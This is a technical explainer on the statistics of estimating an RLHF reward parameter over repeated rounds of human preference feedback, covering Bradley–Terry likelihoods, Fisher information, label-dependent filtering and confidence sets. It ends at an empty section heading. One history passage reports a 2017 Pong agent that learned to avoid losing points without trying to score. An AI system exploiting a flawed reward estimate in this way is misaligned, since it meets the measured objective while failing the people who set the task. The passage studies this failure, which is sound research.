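# Estimating a reward parameter from repeated rounds of human preference feedback

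## How comparisons become a reward estimate, and what a feedback round adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to produce responses people prefer. Nobody has a formula for how useful a response is, so RLHF relies on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical procedure turns many such choices into a numerical score, called the reward, and a training step then shifts the model towards responses with high scores. Developers often repeat this cycle, and each pass is called a round. The adjusted model produces the responses compared in the next round, so each reward estimate affects the data used for the next one. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the estimate better or worse.

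### One prompt and three responses

Suppose a user asks how to get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper, and the model has only three possible answers. Answer A is correct and brief, B is correct and detailed, and C is detailed but wrong because it recommends hot water, which shrinks wool. At the start, the model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. These percentages are the model's policy for this prompt. In general, a policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, where π(a|x) is the probability of response a to prompt x.

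To score the answers, we first describe each one by a list of numbers, its features φ(x,a). Two features are enough here, one for correctness and one for detail, so A is (1, 0), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 1). Real systems use far more features, taken from inside the neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), lists models with 768 to 12,288 features.

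The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, r(x,a) = θ*·φ(x,a). The weight vector θ* is the unknown reward parameter that the procedure estimates. For the wine stain, let θ* be (2, 0.5), so that correctness counts four times as much as detail. Then A has a reward of 2, B has 2.5 and C has 0.5.

### From choices to an estimate

Annotators don't always pick the response with the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that they pick it with a probability that depends only on the difference in reward:

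P(a preferred to a′) = σ(θ*·Δφ), where Δφ = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which equals one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. In the wine example, annotators prefer B to A 62% of the time, A to C 82%, and B to C 88%.

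Given a set of actual choices, one can ask of any candidate θ how probable it makes them. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood,

ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(θ·Δφᵢ),

where Δφᵢ is the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the value of θ that makes this sum largest. As Liu and colleagues note, this is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs, so a large body of existing statistics applies to it.

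The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of all three answers leaves every choice probability unchanged. The added amount can also vary by prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that two reward functions that differ by any function c(x) of the prompt have exactly the same likelihood. Comparisons therefore identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. They can establish that B beats A on the wine question, but not that the user with the wine stain got a better answer than a user with a tax question. In the linear model, a feature that has the same value for every response to a prompt cancels out of Δφ, so no number of comparisons will determine its weight in θ̂. Researchers usually choose the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, rescaled their rewards to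 have mean zero.

### From the estimate to a policy

A policy that simply maximized the estimated reward would give answer B every time. With three answers and a good estimate that might be acceptable. In a real system the estimate has errors, and a policy under strong pressure to score well tends to end up on the responses that the estimate overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before RLHF. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the number β sets its strength:

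J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The policy that maximizes J has a closed form:

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller β makes the factor grow faster. With the true rewards and β = 1, the wine-stain policy moves from 30/10/60 to about 50% A, 28% B and 22% C. With β = 0.5, it moves to 50% A, 45% B and 5% C. The unknown constant c(x) has no effect at this step because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

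The closed form also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β·log Z(x),

and in the difference between two responses to one prompt the awkward Z(x) term cancels. The Bradley–Terry probability then contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) built a training method, DPO, on this substitution. DPO adjusts the policy until the observed choices are as probable as possible, without ever fitting a separate reward model.

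DPO performs the same reward estimation in different variables. If the policy has exactly the form above with r = θ·φ, the DPO objective is the log-likelihood ℓ(θ) and reaches its maximum at the same θ̂. Theorems about DPO in this setting are therefore theorems about estimating the reward parameter. The match is looser with neural networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or the assumed preference model is wrong, while DPO suits cases where the policy network can represent the preferences well.

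### How much a comparison is worth

Some comparisons narrow down θ* a great deal and others hardly at all. Fisher information measures this. For a comparison between two responses from a given sampling policy it is the matrix

I(θ) = E[σ′(θ·Δφ)·Δφ·Δφᵀ],

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) and the expectation runs over the prompts and pairs that the policy produces. After n independent comparisons, the errors in θ̂ have a covariance of roughly I⁻¹/n. More information in some direction means a smaller error in that direction.

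According to the formula, a comparison provides little or no information in two cases. The first is when the two responses have the same features, which makes Δφ and therefore the information zero. Under the starting policy, 46% of wine-stain pairs consist of the same answer twice. The second is when one response has a much higher reward than the other. The factor σ′ peaks at one quarter, when the odds are even, and falls below 0.007 once the rewards differ by 5. The outcome of such a comparison is easy to predict, so observing it adds little information. The most useful pairs differ a lot in their features but have nearly equal rewards.

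The direction of the difference between two answers also matters. Comparing A with B gives no information about the weight on correctness, because both answers are correct. The accuracy of each estimated weight therefore depends on which answers the policy produces, and RLHF changes which answers it produces. The table gives the standard error of each estimated weight after 1,000 comparisons from three different policies, calculated from the matrix above.

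| Policy that produces the pairs | Share of answer C | Error in correctness weight (true value 2) | Error in detail weight (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| After an update with β = 1 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| After an update with β = 0.5 | 5% | 0.29 | 0.10 |

In this toy problem with three answers, the gentle update improves the estimates of both weights. The aggressive update halves the error in the detail weight but leaves the correctness weight less certain than it was at the start, because the wrong answer now rarely appears and annotators seldom compare it with a right one. These figures count only the fresh comparisons. A developer who also keeps the old ones can add the information from both sets.

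### Three meanings of an accurate estimate

The correctness weight has become uncertain, and whether that matters depends on what the estimate is for. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from authors who have different purposes in mind.

The strictest standard is a small error in the parameter itself, measured as the distance between θ̂ and θ*. A weaker standard is accurate reward differences between responses the target policy would produce. The error is then the average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·Δφ)² over pairs of those responses, so a wrong weight on a feature that never varies among them does not add to it. The last standard is low regret, which measures the policy's performance directly. Chen and colleagues define regret as the shortfall in value against the best policy, summed over all rounds. Substituting the closed form into J shows that the shortfall of a policy π in a single round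 is β·KL(π‖π*), where π* is the target policy.

In the wine stain example, two estimates with the same parameter error differ widely in reward error and lost value. With β = 0.5, one team overestimates the weight on correctness by 1, and another overestimates the weight on detail by 1. The first team's mistake affects only pairs that include answer C, which make up about 9% of pairs under the target policy, so its mean squared error in reward differences is 0.09. The second team's is 0.50. The loss in value is about 0.015 per response for the first team and 0.16 for the second, about eleven times as much.

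The first team was also lucky in the direction of its error, because ignorance about a bad response does little harm only while the estimate ranks that response low enough. If the team had underestimated correctness by 1, answer C would have come back to 28% of responses, for a loss of 0.14.

When the features are bounded, a small parameter error guarantees accurate reward differences and low regret. The reverse does not hold, so a proof of low regret does not show that θ* has been learned, and a proof that θ̂ converges slowly along some direction does not show that the policy is worse as a result. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure both the parameter error and the divergence between the learned policy and the target policy. They consider matching the target a stricter and more natural goal than a high reward,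 because a policy that has collapsed onto a few responses can still earn a high reward.

Practitioners mostly can't compute these quantities because they don't know θ*. Instead, they report how often the reward model predicts the annotator's choice on comparisons it has not seen. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum at 60–75% and warn against assuming that reward-model accuracy, reward during training and final performance move together. A figure in that range is hard to interpret on its own, because even someone who knew θ* exactly would correctly predict only 62% of the choices between answers A and B.

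### A short history of repeated rounds

Deep-learning work on human preferences used repeated feedback from the start. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The agent acted and learned from the current reward estimate while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward network trained on all the comparisons so far. The researchers also tried gathering every comparison at the start of training, but this worked poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. They attributed the failure to the agent's behaviour moving away from the clips used to fit the reward estimate, which captured only part of the true reward. These tests used artificial labels computed from the game's real score, so human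 inconsistency can't have caused the failure.

Five years later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this loop to train language models. They had noticed that reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a lack of comparisons between good responses. So they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its responses, mixed these with the old data, and retrained their reward models and policies, repeating the process roughly every week. They worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so they gave annotators several versions of the model at the same time.

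Their controlled experiment compared two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons were mostly of responses from early models. The second's were split equally among responses from those early models, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the repeatedly updated policies. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. Since the amount of data was the same, the source of the responses must have made the difference. However, the experiment covered only helpfulness, and it measured the policy rather than the reward parameter. It also can't separate the benefit of repeated feedback rounds from the benefit of more varied data.

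They also found that the final reward model predicted 74% of choices on the early data but only 67% on the data from updated policies. This fits the mathematics above, since the options compared in later rounds were more closely matched.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gave much the same reason for repeating, that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on kinds of responses missing from its training data. Annotations arrived in weekly batches, and the developers collected comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credited the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that the approach works, but noted that their data, models and training details were not fully public, and set out an open recipe.

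*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the fullest account of the mechanics, describing six rounds. For each prompt, annotators saw responses from two different models, which makes identical pairs less likely, and rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale. The reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected up to that point, while DPO used only the latest batches. Neither used the pairs in which annotators saw little difference. Discarding those pairs selects comparisons by their outcome, so the remaining choices look more decisive than annotators really were, and a Bradley–Terry fit to them will tend to exaggerate the differences in reward.

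Less information is public about more recent practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, explains how Llama 2's comparisons trained its reward models but reports finding no related information in follow-up work. The Llama 3 paper does, however, say which comparisons went into which stage. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) names Claude and the Llama series as real systems that use repeated rounds, citing documents from 2022 to 2024.

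Research papers describe their feedback loops in detail, but those loops often have no human raters. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) runs three rounds of DPO on a small Llama model. A second model scores the responses to create the preference pairs, and the experimenters flip some of the labels at random to imitate noise. Because the second model's rewards are known, researchers can check a policy against them, but this setup can't show whether human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

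### Four views of the loop

Researchers agree on the basic cycle but disagree about where it leads. In Chen and colleagues' version, the current policy produces two responses to a new prompt, and an annotator chooses between them. Refitting to the dataset with this choice added updates the reward estimate, and the closed form turns that estimate into the next policy.

Kim and colleagues hold that sampling from the current policy is enough to improve the estimate, because each update brings the policy closer to the responses that matter and so makes the next batch more informative. Li and colleagues, among others, reply that comparisons must be chosen deliberately, since a policy that relies on its own randomness may never produce the best responses. Others argue that the loop corrupts the estimate, because when the assumed reward model is wrong, the estimate converges to a value that depends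 on which responses the policy happened to produce. Some deny that there is a single reward parameter to find, because annotators want different things and an average of their preferences may describe none of them.

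## Why choosing comparisons from past results leaves the likelihood valid

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with one fixed θ*, a developer can use all the earlier labels to choose which responses to compare next and still fit the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood. The fit takes each pair of responses as given and uses only which one won. The choice of pairs therefore affects how informative the labels are about θ*, but not how the labels depend on θ*. A poll is different because it averages over the streets visited, so a pollster who kept returning to the streets with the most agreeable answers would misjudge the town.

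### Separating the labels from the sampling

Write comparison i as a prompt xᵢ, two responses aᵢ and aᵢ′, and a label yᵢ that equals 1 if the annotator picks aᵢ and 0 otherwise. Let Δφᵢ now stand for the features of aᵢ minus those of aᵢ′, whichever of them won. The probability of the whole record, over all rounds, is a product with one factor per comparison:

Πᵢ q(xᵢ) · πᵢ(aᵢ|xᵢ)·πᵢ(aᵢ′|xᵢ) · σ(θ*·Δφᵢ)^yᵢ·(1 − σ(θ*·Δφᵢ))^(1−yᵢ)

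Here q is the distribution of prompts and πᵢ is the policy used for comparison i. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (Shen, Zenati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product of three factors (context, sampling and outcome) for any experiment in which earlier outcomes influence later actions.

θ* plainly appears in the label terms at the end. It might seem to belong in the sampling terms too, since training aims at a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(θ*·φ/β). But no developer can run that policy. The policy that writes the responses uses θ̂, which is a calculation on earlier comparisons. In the wine-stain case, anyone holding the first round's choices, π_ref and β could work out the second round's probabilities for answers A, B and C without knowing θ*. If answer B turns up more often in the second round, the cause is a set of choices already in the record,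 and treating B's popularity as fresh evidence would count those choices twice.

Taking the logarithm therefore gives

log-probability of the record = ℓ(θ) + terms that do not contain θ,

where ℓ(θ) is the same log-likelihood as for comparisons fixed in advance. The value of θ that maximizes one maximizes the other. Random seeds in training make no difference, and neither does sampling from several old models at once or picking the best of many drafts, because θ* affects those steps only through the record. The reference policy may owe something to human taste, having learned from human writing. But it existed before the first comparison, so taking it as given costs at most a little unused evidence.

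The developer doesn't need to know the sampling probabilities. Shen and colleagues leave them unspecified and let them vary arbitrarily from step to step. Some other methods need them. For example, *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) assumes that the analyst knows the rule that set each selection probability from past data. This difference matters for language models because a team may have kept an old checkpoint's responses but lost the checkpoint itself, which it would need to compute the probabilities.

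### Why the estimate converges

A valid likelihood is of little use unless its maximum approaches θ*. To see when it does, take the derivative of ℓ at the true parameter, which statisticians call the score:

Sₙ = Σᵢ [yᵢ − σ(θ*·Δφᵢ)]·Δφᵢ

Each bracket is a label minus its probability, so it measures how surprising the choice was. Annotators prefer answer A to answer C 82% of the time. A win for A contributes +0.18 and a loss contributes −0.82, and these average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. This is true no matter how the developer chose to compare A with C. The score is therefore a martingale, a running total whose expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far.

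In a martingale, the surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, even when the pairs themselves depend heavily on each other. Their variances simply add up, to

Jₙ = Σᵢ σ′(θ*·Δφᵢ)·Δφᵢ·Δφᵢᵀ.

Jₙ is the Fisher information summed over the pairs that were compared. Close to θ*, the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic with curvature Jₙ, so θ̂ − θ* ≈ Jₙ⁻¹·Sₙ. With a single parameter, Sₙ is typically about √Jₙ in size, so the error is about 1/√Jₙ and stops shrinking if Jₙ stops growing. For example, the error is around 0.1 when Jₙ is 100 and around 0.01 when Jₙ is 10,000.

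With many parameters, information has to keep growing in every direction along which responses to the same prompt can differ. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, gave the classic condition for linear regression with inputs that depend on past outcomes. The condition uses the eigenvalues of ΣΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ, which measure how much comparing has taken place along each principal direction. The smallest eigenvalue must grow without limit and faster than the logarithm of the largest. Chen, Hu and Ying (1999), in *Strong Consistency of Maximum Quasi-Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*, proved similar results for a family that includes logistic regression. When the inputs are fixed in advance, the smallest eigenvalue only has to grow without limit. The logarithmic requirement is added for adaptive choice, to guard against a sampling rule that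 follows past noise closely enough to reinforce it.

With bounded features, the largest eigenvalue grows no faster than n, so the smallest must grow faster than log n. It does if every direction receives a constant share of the comparisons, however small, but not if comparisons in some direction eventually stop.

In theory, the KL penalty provides such a constant share. Suppose the developer caps the reward estimates so that those for two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than R. The closed form then gives every response at least exp(−R/β) times its reference probability, and every pair at least exp(−2R/β) times. If pairs drawn from π_ref would give information in every direction, and the developer keeps the same π_ref and β, each later round must also give information in every direction at some minimum rate. The estimate therefore converges without deliberate exploration.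 But the minimum can be very small. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier for a pair is about two in a billion. Many theorems assume an adequate rate instead of deriving one. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every round adds a fixed minimum of information in all directions, whichever policies its algorithm could have reached by then.

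### A good response with a 1% chance

How fast information accumulates depends on the policy, and this dependence is easy to compute when there is only one unknown. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one and an ordinary one, and the reference policy gives the good one 1% of the time. The good response's true reward is higher by θ* = 1, so annotators prefer it 73% of the time. This difference in reward is the unknown to estimate.

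Identical pairs again provide no information. If the policy gives the good response with probability p, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs contain both responses, and each of these pairs provides σ′(1) ≈ 0.197 units of information. The standard error after n pairs is 1/√(n·2p(1 − p)·0.197). The table uses n = 10,000.

| Policy that produces the pairs | Share of the good response | Pairs with two different responses | Standard error of the reward advantage |
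|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 2% | 0.16 |
| Target policy, β = 0.25 | 36% | 46% | 0.033 |
| Target policy, β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.24 |

Sampling pairs from the target policy at β = 0.25 instead of the reference policy improves the estimate as much as collecting 23 times as many pairs would. The best sampler produces the two responses equally often, which happens at β ≈ 0.22. Below β ≈ 0.11, the target policy is a worse source of comparisons than the untrained reference, because the ordinary response becomes too rare. At β = 0.1, it is as rare as the good response is under the reference.

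These figures treat each policy as a fixed sampler and include only the information in the labels. A real developer samples with an estimate instead of θ*, but that does little harm here. If the estimate from 10,000 reference-policy pairs were one standard error too low or too high, 35% to 50% of pairs from the second-round policy at β = 0.25 would still contain both responses.

The loss at β = 0.1 also applies only to the new batch. Pooling that batch with the old comparisons, for 10,000 pairs from each of the three policies, gives a standard error of 0.032, compared with 0.033 without the third batch. The last 10,000 labels cost as much as each earlier batch but reduced the standard error by only about 0.001.

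A poor estimate at β = 0.1 also does not imply a poor policy. If the estimate is 0.76, which is one standard error too low, the resulting policy gives the good response 95% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the target policy. This lowers J by about 0.007, while the total gain over the reference policy is 0.53. The developer is learning almost nothing more about the reward advantage at this stage, but knowing it more precisely would barely change the responses.

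If β keeps falling, useful (mixed) pairs almost disappear. At β = 0.05, the expected number in a batch of 10,000 is 0.004. A schedule that halved β every round would therefore collect only a finite amount of information however long it ran, and the estimate would never converge to θ*, even though the likelihood would remain valid throughout.

### Practices that break the argument

The martingale argument requires that, given the pair and everything that happened earlier, the first response wins with probability σ(θ*·Δφ). Some common data collection practices violate this condition. Shen and colleagues assume it in a general form, where outcomes depend only on the context and action, and *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) relies on the same condition.

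One is to filter comparisons after seeing the labels. Suppose a comparison survives the filter with probability s₁ if the first response won and s₀ if the second won. Among the survivors, the log-odds of a win for the first response are

θ*·Δφ + log(s₁/s₀).

If a filter depends only on the pair, then s₁ = s₀ and the extra term vanishes. Developers can therefore remove duplicates, overlong responses, or pairs to which the current reward model gives almost equal scores, provided they decide before the label arrives. This may discard useful information, but it doesn't distort the likelihood of the remaining comparisons.

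Filtering comparisons by their labels does distort the likelihood. Suppose the developer in the 1% example suspects careless annotators and discards half of the comparisons in which the ordinary response won. The good response then wins 84% of the surviving comparisons instead of 73%, and the estimate converges to 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69. At β = 0.25 the resulting policy gives the good response 90% of the time, when the target is 36%. Collecting more data narrows the error bars but doesn't correct the estimate. If the developer discards every label that contradicts the current reward model, the surviving comparisons all agree with it, and the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated rewards grow towards infinity. The Llama 3 team's rule of dropping pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal is a milder case, since strength of preference is part of the label. A developer who knows the survival probabilities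 can add log(s₁/s₀) to the model as a known offset. Otherwise the simplest remedy is to keep every comparison.

Unrecorded selection can have the same effect. For example, annotators may skip pairs they find difficult, and the database may store only completed comparisons. Two pairs with identical feature differences can vary in how clear the winner is to a particular person. If only the clear ones are recorded, the data make people's choices look more decisive than they are. This problem arises when the hidden reason for selecting a pair helps predict its label once the features are known. An engineer can pick next week's prompts from a private hunch about which topics need work, and the likelihood stays valid if the hunch has no bearing on which option wins a given pair. Stopping a round early because the results look good also leaves the likelihood valid, since the labels already collected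 determine that decision.

The premise also fails when the deployed model influences the labels, for instance because annotators come to prefer its style, or because a developer labels pairs with an AI judge and retrains it between rounds. The odds of each label for the same pair then change over time, so the label terms no longer share a single θ*.

### The bound for comparisons collected in advance

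Standard errors from Fisher information are approximations for large samples. Theorists who want a guarantee at a given n usually start from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume a linear reward with d known, bounded features, a limit on the size of θ*, and a dataset collected beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate then satisfies

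‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where Σ = (1/n)·ΣᵢΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ and ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv).

C is a constant, and γ is the smallest slope σ′ over the permitted rewards. Apart from these, the error is of order √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The formula requires Σ to be invertible on the relevant directions. The full version adds a small regularization term for cases where it isn't.

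The log-likelihood curves by at least γΣ per comparison, so a parameter far from θ* in the Σ norm incurs a large likelihood penalty. Since θ̂ has at least as high a likelihood as θ*, the score at θ* must be large enough to offset that penalty. The score is a sum of n independent prediction errors, and a concentration inequality limits its average size to about √(d/n). Dividing by the curvature gives the bound.

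The factor 1/γ can be large. If rewards may differ by as much as 5, γ is about 0.0066 and the bound is 150 times larger than √(d/n). This is a worst case, in which the rewards in every pair differ as much as the assumptions allow.

A subtler weakness of the norm is that errors on pairs the annotators didn't compare barely affect it, because its square is the average squared error in reward difference over the pairs they did compare. In the 1% example, the typical error in this norm is 0.023 in all three rows of the table, although the standard error of the reward advantage varies sevenfold. The reference policy's pairs are mostly identical responses, for which any estimate gets the reward difference right, and these pairs pull the average down. The error for a particular feature difference v is the norm multiplied by √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). For the good response against the ordinary one, this multiplier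 is 7.1 under the reference policy, 1.5 under the target at β = 0.25 and 10.6 at β = 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues constructed an example in which the hidden error ruins the policy. Their four responses have features (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), omitting a feature that is always zero, and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. The rewards are therefore −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so the fourth response is best. The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of the first response with the second, which give information only about the small weight. Only one comparison, between the second and third responses, gives information about the large weight.

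The second response wins that comparison 27% of the time, despite being worse. When it does, the fit makes the first weight positive and pushes it up to the limit the analyst has set. A policy that picks the highest estimated reward then chooses the first or second response and loses at least 1. Only one such comparison is ever made, so the average loss stays above 0.1 for every n. At n = 10,000, an error of more than 2 in the first weight adds only about 0.02 to the norm.

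When the dataset can't grow, they use pessimism, judging each policy by the lowest value the remaining uncertainty allows. The first two responses then score badly because their value depends on a weight that one comparison can't determine. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

When Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to nonlinear rewards, such as those given by neural networks, an extra term remained that doesn't shrink as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this term for sufficiently smooth reward functions and large enough samples. The result still requires the comparisons to be informative in every direction, this time measured by how the reward difference responds to each parameter of the network.

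### A confidence set for comparisons chosen along the way

The likelihood carries over to repeated rounds, but this proof doesn't, because it holds the list of pairs fixed and treats the labels as independent given that list. In a feedback loop, the list contains information about some of the labels. If good responses become common in the second round, annotators probably chose them in the first. Given the full list of pairs, the first round's labels therefore no longer have their Bradley–Terry probabilities.

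The way round this is to condition only on the past. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, follow the likelihood ratio between a candidate θ and the truth:

Mₙ(θ) = Πᵢ P(yᵢ | pair i; θ) / P(yᵢ | pair i; θ*)

Let p be the candidate's probability that the first response wins the next comparison, and let p* be the true probability. The comparison multiplies the likelihood ratio of the candidate to the truth by p/p* with probability p*, and by (1 − p)/(1 − p*) otherwise, so the expected value of this factor is p + (1 − p) = 1. This holds for every pair, so the ratio is a martingale even when past results determine which pair is compared. Because the ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of it ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

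The ratio for a single candidate isn't enough, because θ̂ is whichever candidate fits the data best. Lee and colleagues average the ratio over a range of candidates chosen before any data arrive. The average is still a martingale, and they then relate it to the maximum. Their confidence set contains every θ whose log-likelihood is below the maximum by at most log(1/δ) plus a term of order d·log(n/d).

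Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this result to obtain an ellipsoid centred on the estimate:

(θ − θ̂ₙ)ᵀ·Vₙ·(θ − θ̂ₙ) ≤ ρₙ², where Vₙ = λI + ΣᵢΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ

Here λ is a small positive constant, and ρₙ² is of order (1/γ)·(log(1/δ) + d·log(n/d)) + λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* after every comparison simultaneously. A developer can therefore check the results, change the sampling policy, or stop at any time without invalidating this guarantee.

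Since Vₙ is roughly nΣ, dividing by n recovers the √(d/n) rate of the offline bound, apart from the factor log(n/d). For a million comparisons and 4,096 features, that logarithm is about 5.5, which would make the set a little more than twice as wide if the constants were equal. The newer bound is tighter in another respect, because it contains 1/√γ where Zhu and colleagues have 1/γ. When rewards differ by up to 5, this multiplies the bound by 12 instead of 150.

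The guarantee still requires a wider interval than a textbook calculation gives. In the 1% example with 10,000 pairs from the target policy at β = 0.25, a 95% interval from the standard error extends 0.065 either side of the estimate. The likelihood-ratio set of Lee and colleagues extends about 0.18, if the analyst assumes beforehand that the advantage is at most 2 in size. Part of the extra width is needed to keep the set valid at every moment and under every sampling rule. The narrower interval relies on normally distributed errors, and Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail under adaptive sampling even when the estimate converges. In small samples, adaptive choice can also bias an estimate, as *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows for simple averages.

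An ellipsoid also shows where the estimate is uncertain, which a single norm hides, because it is long in the directions that annotators have seldom compared. In Zhang and colleagues' version, which applies directly to reward differences, the error in the estimated difference is at most a common multiplier times √(ΔφᵀVₙ⁻¹Δφ) for every prompt and every pair of responses at once. The less a pair resembles those in the record, the wider its margin. When they train language models, however, they replace the theoretical multiplier, which is cumbersome to compute, with one scaled to the typical uncertainty of past comparisons. The margins still rank pairs by how little the record covers them, but the stated probability that they contain the true difference no longer applies.

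## The view that on-policy rounds improve the estimate unaided

The likelihood stays valid from round to round, but this doesn't determine how fast the estimate improves. Kim and colleagues argue that the estimate improves quickly and that the developer only has to repeat the cycle, because each update makes the next batch more informative. They call this coverage improvement.

In the earlier example, where a good response has a 1% chance and β = 0.25, one mediocre batch removes most of the reference policy's 23-fold disadvantage as a source of comparisons.

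### Measuring coverage

To turn this into a theorem, Kim and colleagues compare how much the responses of two policies vary. The feature covariance of a policy π is

Cov(π) = E[(φ(x,a) − φ̄(x))·(φ(x,a) − φ̄(x))ᵀ],

where φ̄(x) is the policy's average feature vector for prompt x. If two responses to a prompt come independently from π, the average of ΔφΔφᵀ is exactly 2·Cov(π). Apart from the weights σ′, then, Cov(π) measures the information in the policy's pairs.

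The coverage number of a sampling policy π is the smallest C such that vᵀCov(π*)v ≤ C·vᵀCov(π)v for every direction v, where π* is the target policy. In the 1% example, the reference policy has a coverage number of 23, which means that in some direction the target's responses have 23 times the variance of the reference policy's.

A policy depends on θ only through θ/β, so let u = ‖θ̂ − θ*‖/β be the error in units of β, or scaled error, and let R be the largest possible value of ‖θ*‖/β. The reference policy corresponds to θ = 0, so the scaled error starts at R or less. Local coverage C(u) is the worst coverage number among all policies whose scaled error is at most u. It equals 1 at u = 0, and it is at most exp(2u) if the feature vectors have length at most 1. This bound can be very loose. In the 1% example, the reference policy is at u = 4, where the bound is 2,981 and the actual value is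 23.

### What one round achieves

Suppose the current policy has scaled error uₖ. The developer samples n pairs from it, collects labels and runs DPO on this new batch alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, the next error satisfies

uₖ₊₁² ≤ A·C(uₖ)/n, where A = 52·exp(4βR)·d·log(9βRn/δ) / (λβ²),

as long as the resulting bound on uₖ₊₁ is at most R and at most 1/(2β). Here d is the number of features and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Cov(π*).

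The proof first bounds the error in the predicted choice probabilities. On pairs like those it was fitted to, the maximum likelihood estimate has a mean squared error of order d·log(n)/n in these probabilities. The slope of the logistic curve is bounded away from zero over the permitted rewards, so this also bounds the mean squared error in reward differences, with an extra factor of exp(4βR). That error equals 2(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀCov(πₖ)(θ̂ − θ*), where πₖ is the policy that generated the responses. Replacing Cov(πₖ) with Cov(π*) multiplies the bound by C(uₖ), and dividing by λ then gives a bound on the squared Euclidean distance between θ̂ and θ*.

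Each fit uses only its own batch, so the pairs are independent given the policy, and the proof avoids the complications of adaptive sampling. But the developer throws away every earlier label.

The factor 1/λ matters because coverage is measured relative to the target. In the 1% example with β = 0.1, the target's pairs hardly vary. The reference policy then has a coverage number of 0.45, which is better than perfect, but neither policy produces many useful pairs. Cov(π*) is about 0.0045, compared with 0.23 at β = 0.25. An aggressive update can therefore improve coverage while the parameter becomes harder to learn, as happened with the correctness weight in the wine-stain example.

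In a single round, a developer who only wants accurate reward differences between the target's own responses can ignore λ. Over many rounds, λ matters again because the next round's coverage depends on the plain distance between θ̂ and θ*. Kim and colleagues have a variant that depends on neither λ nor coverage, but it mixes in comparisons from a preferential optimal design, which is a form of deliberate selection.

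The bound also assumes that some θ reproduces the annotators' choice probabilities exactly. If the target policy lies outside the model, an additive error term is expected to remain. If the labels come from a flawed judge, the estimate converges to the judge's preferences.

### How the error shrinks from round to round

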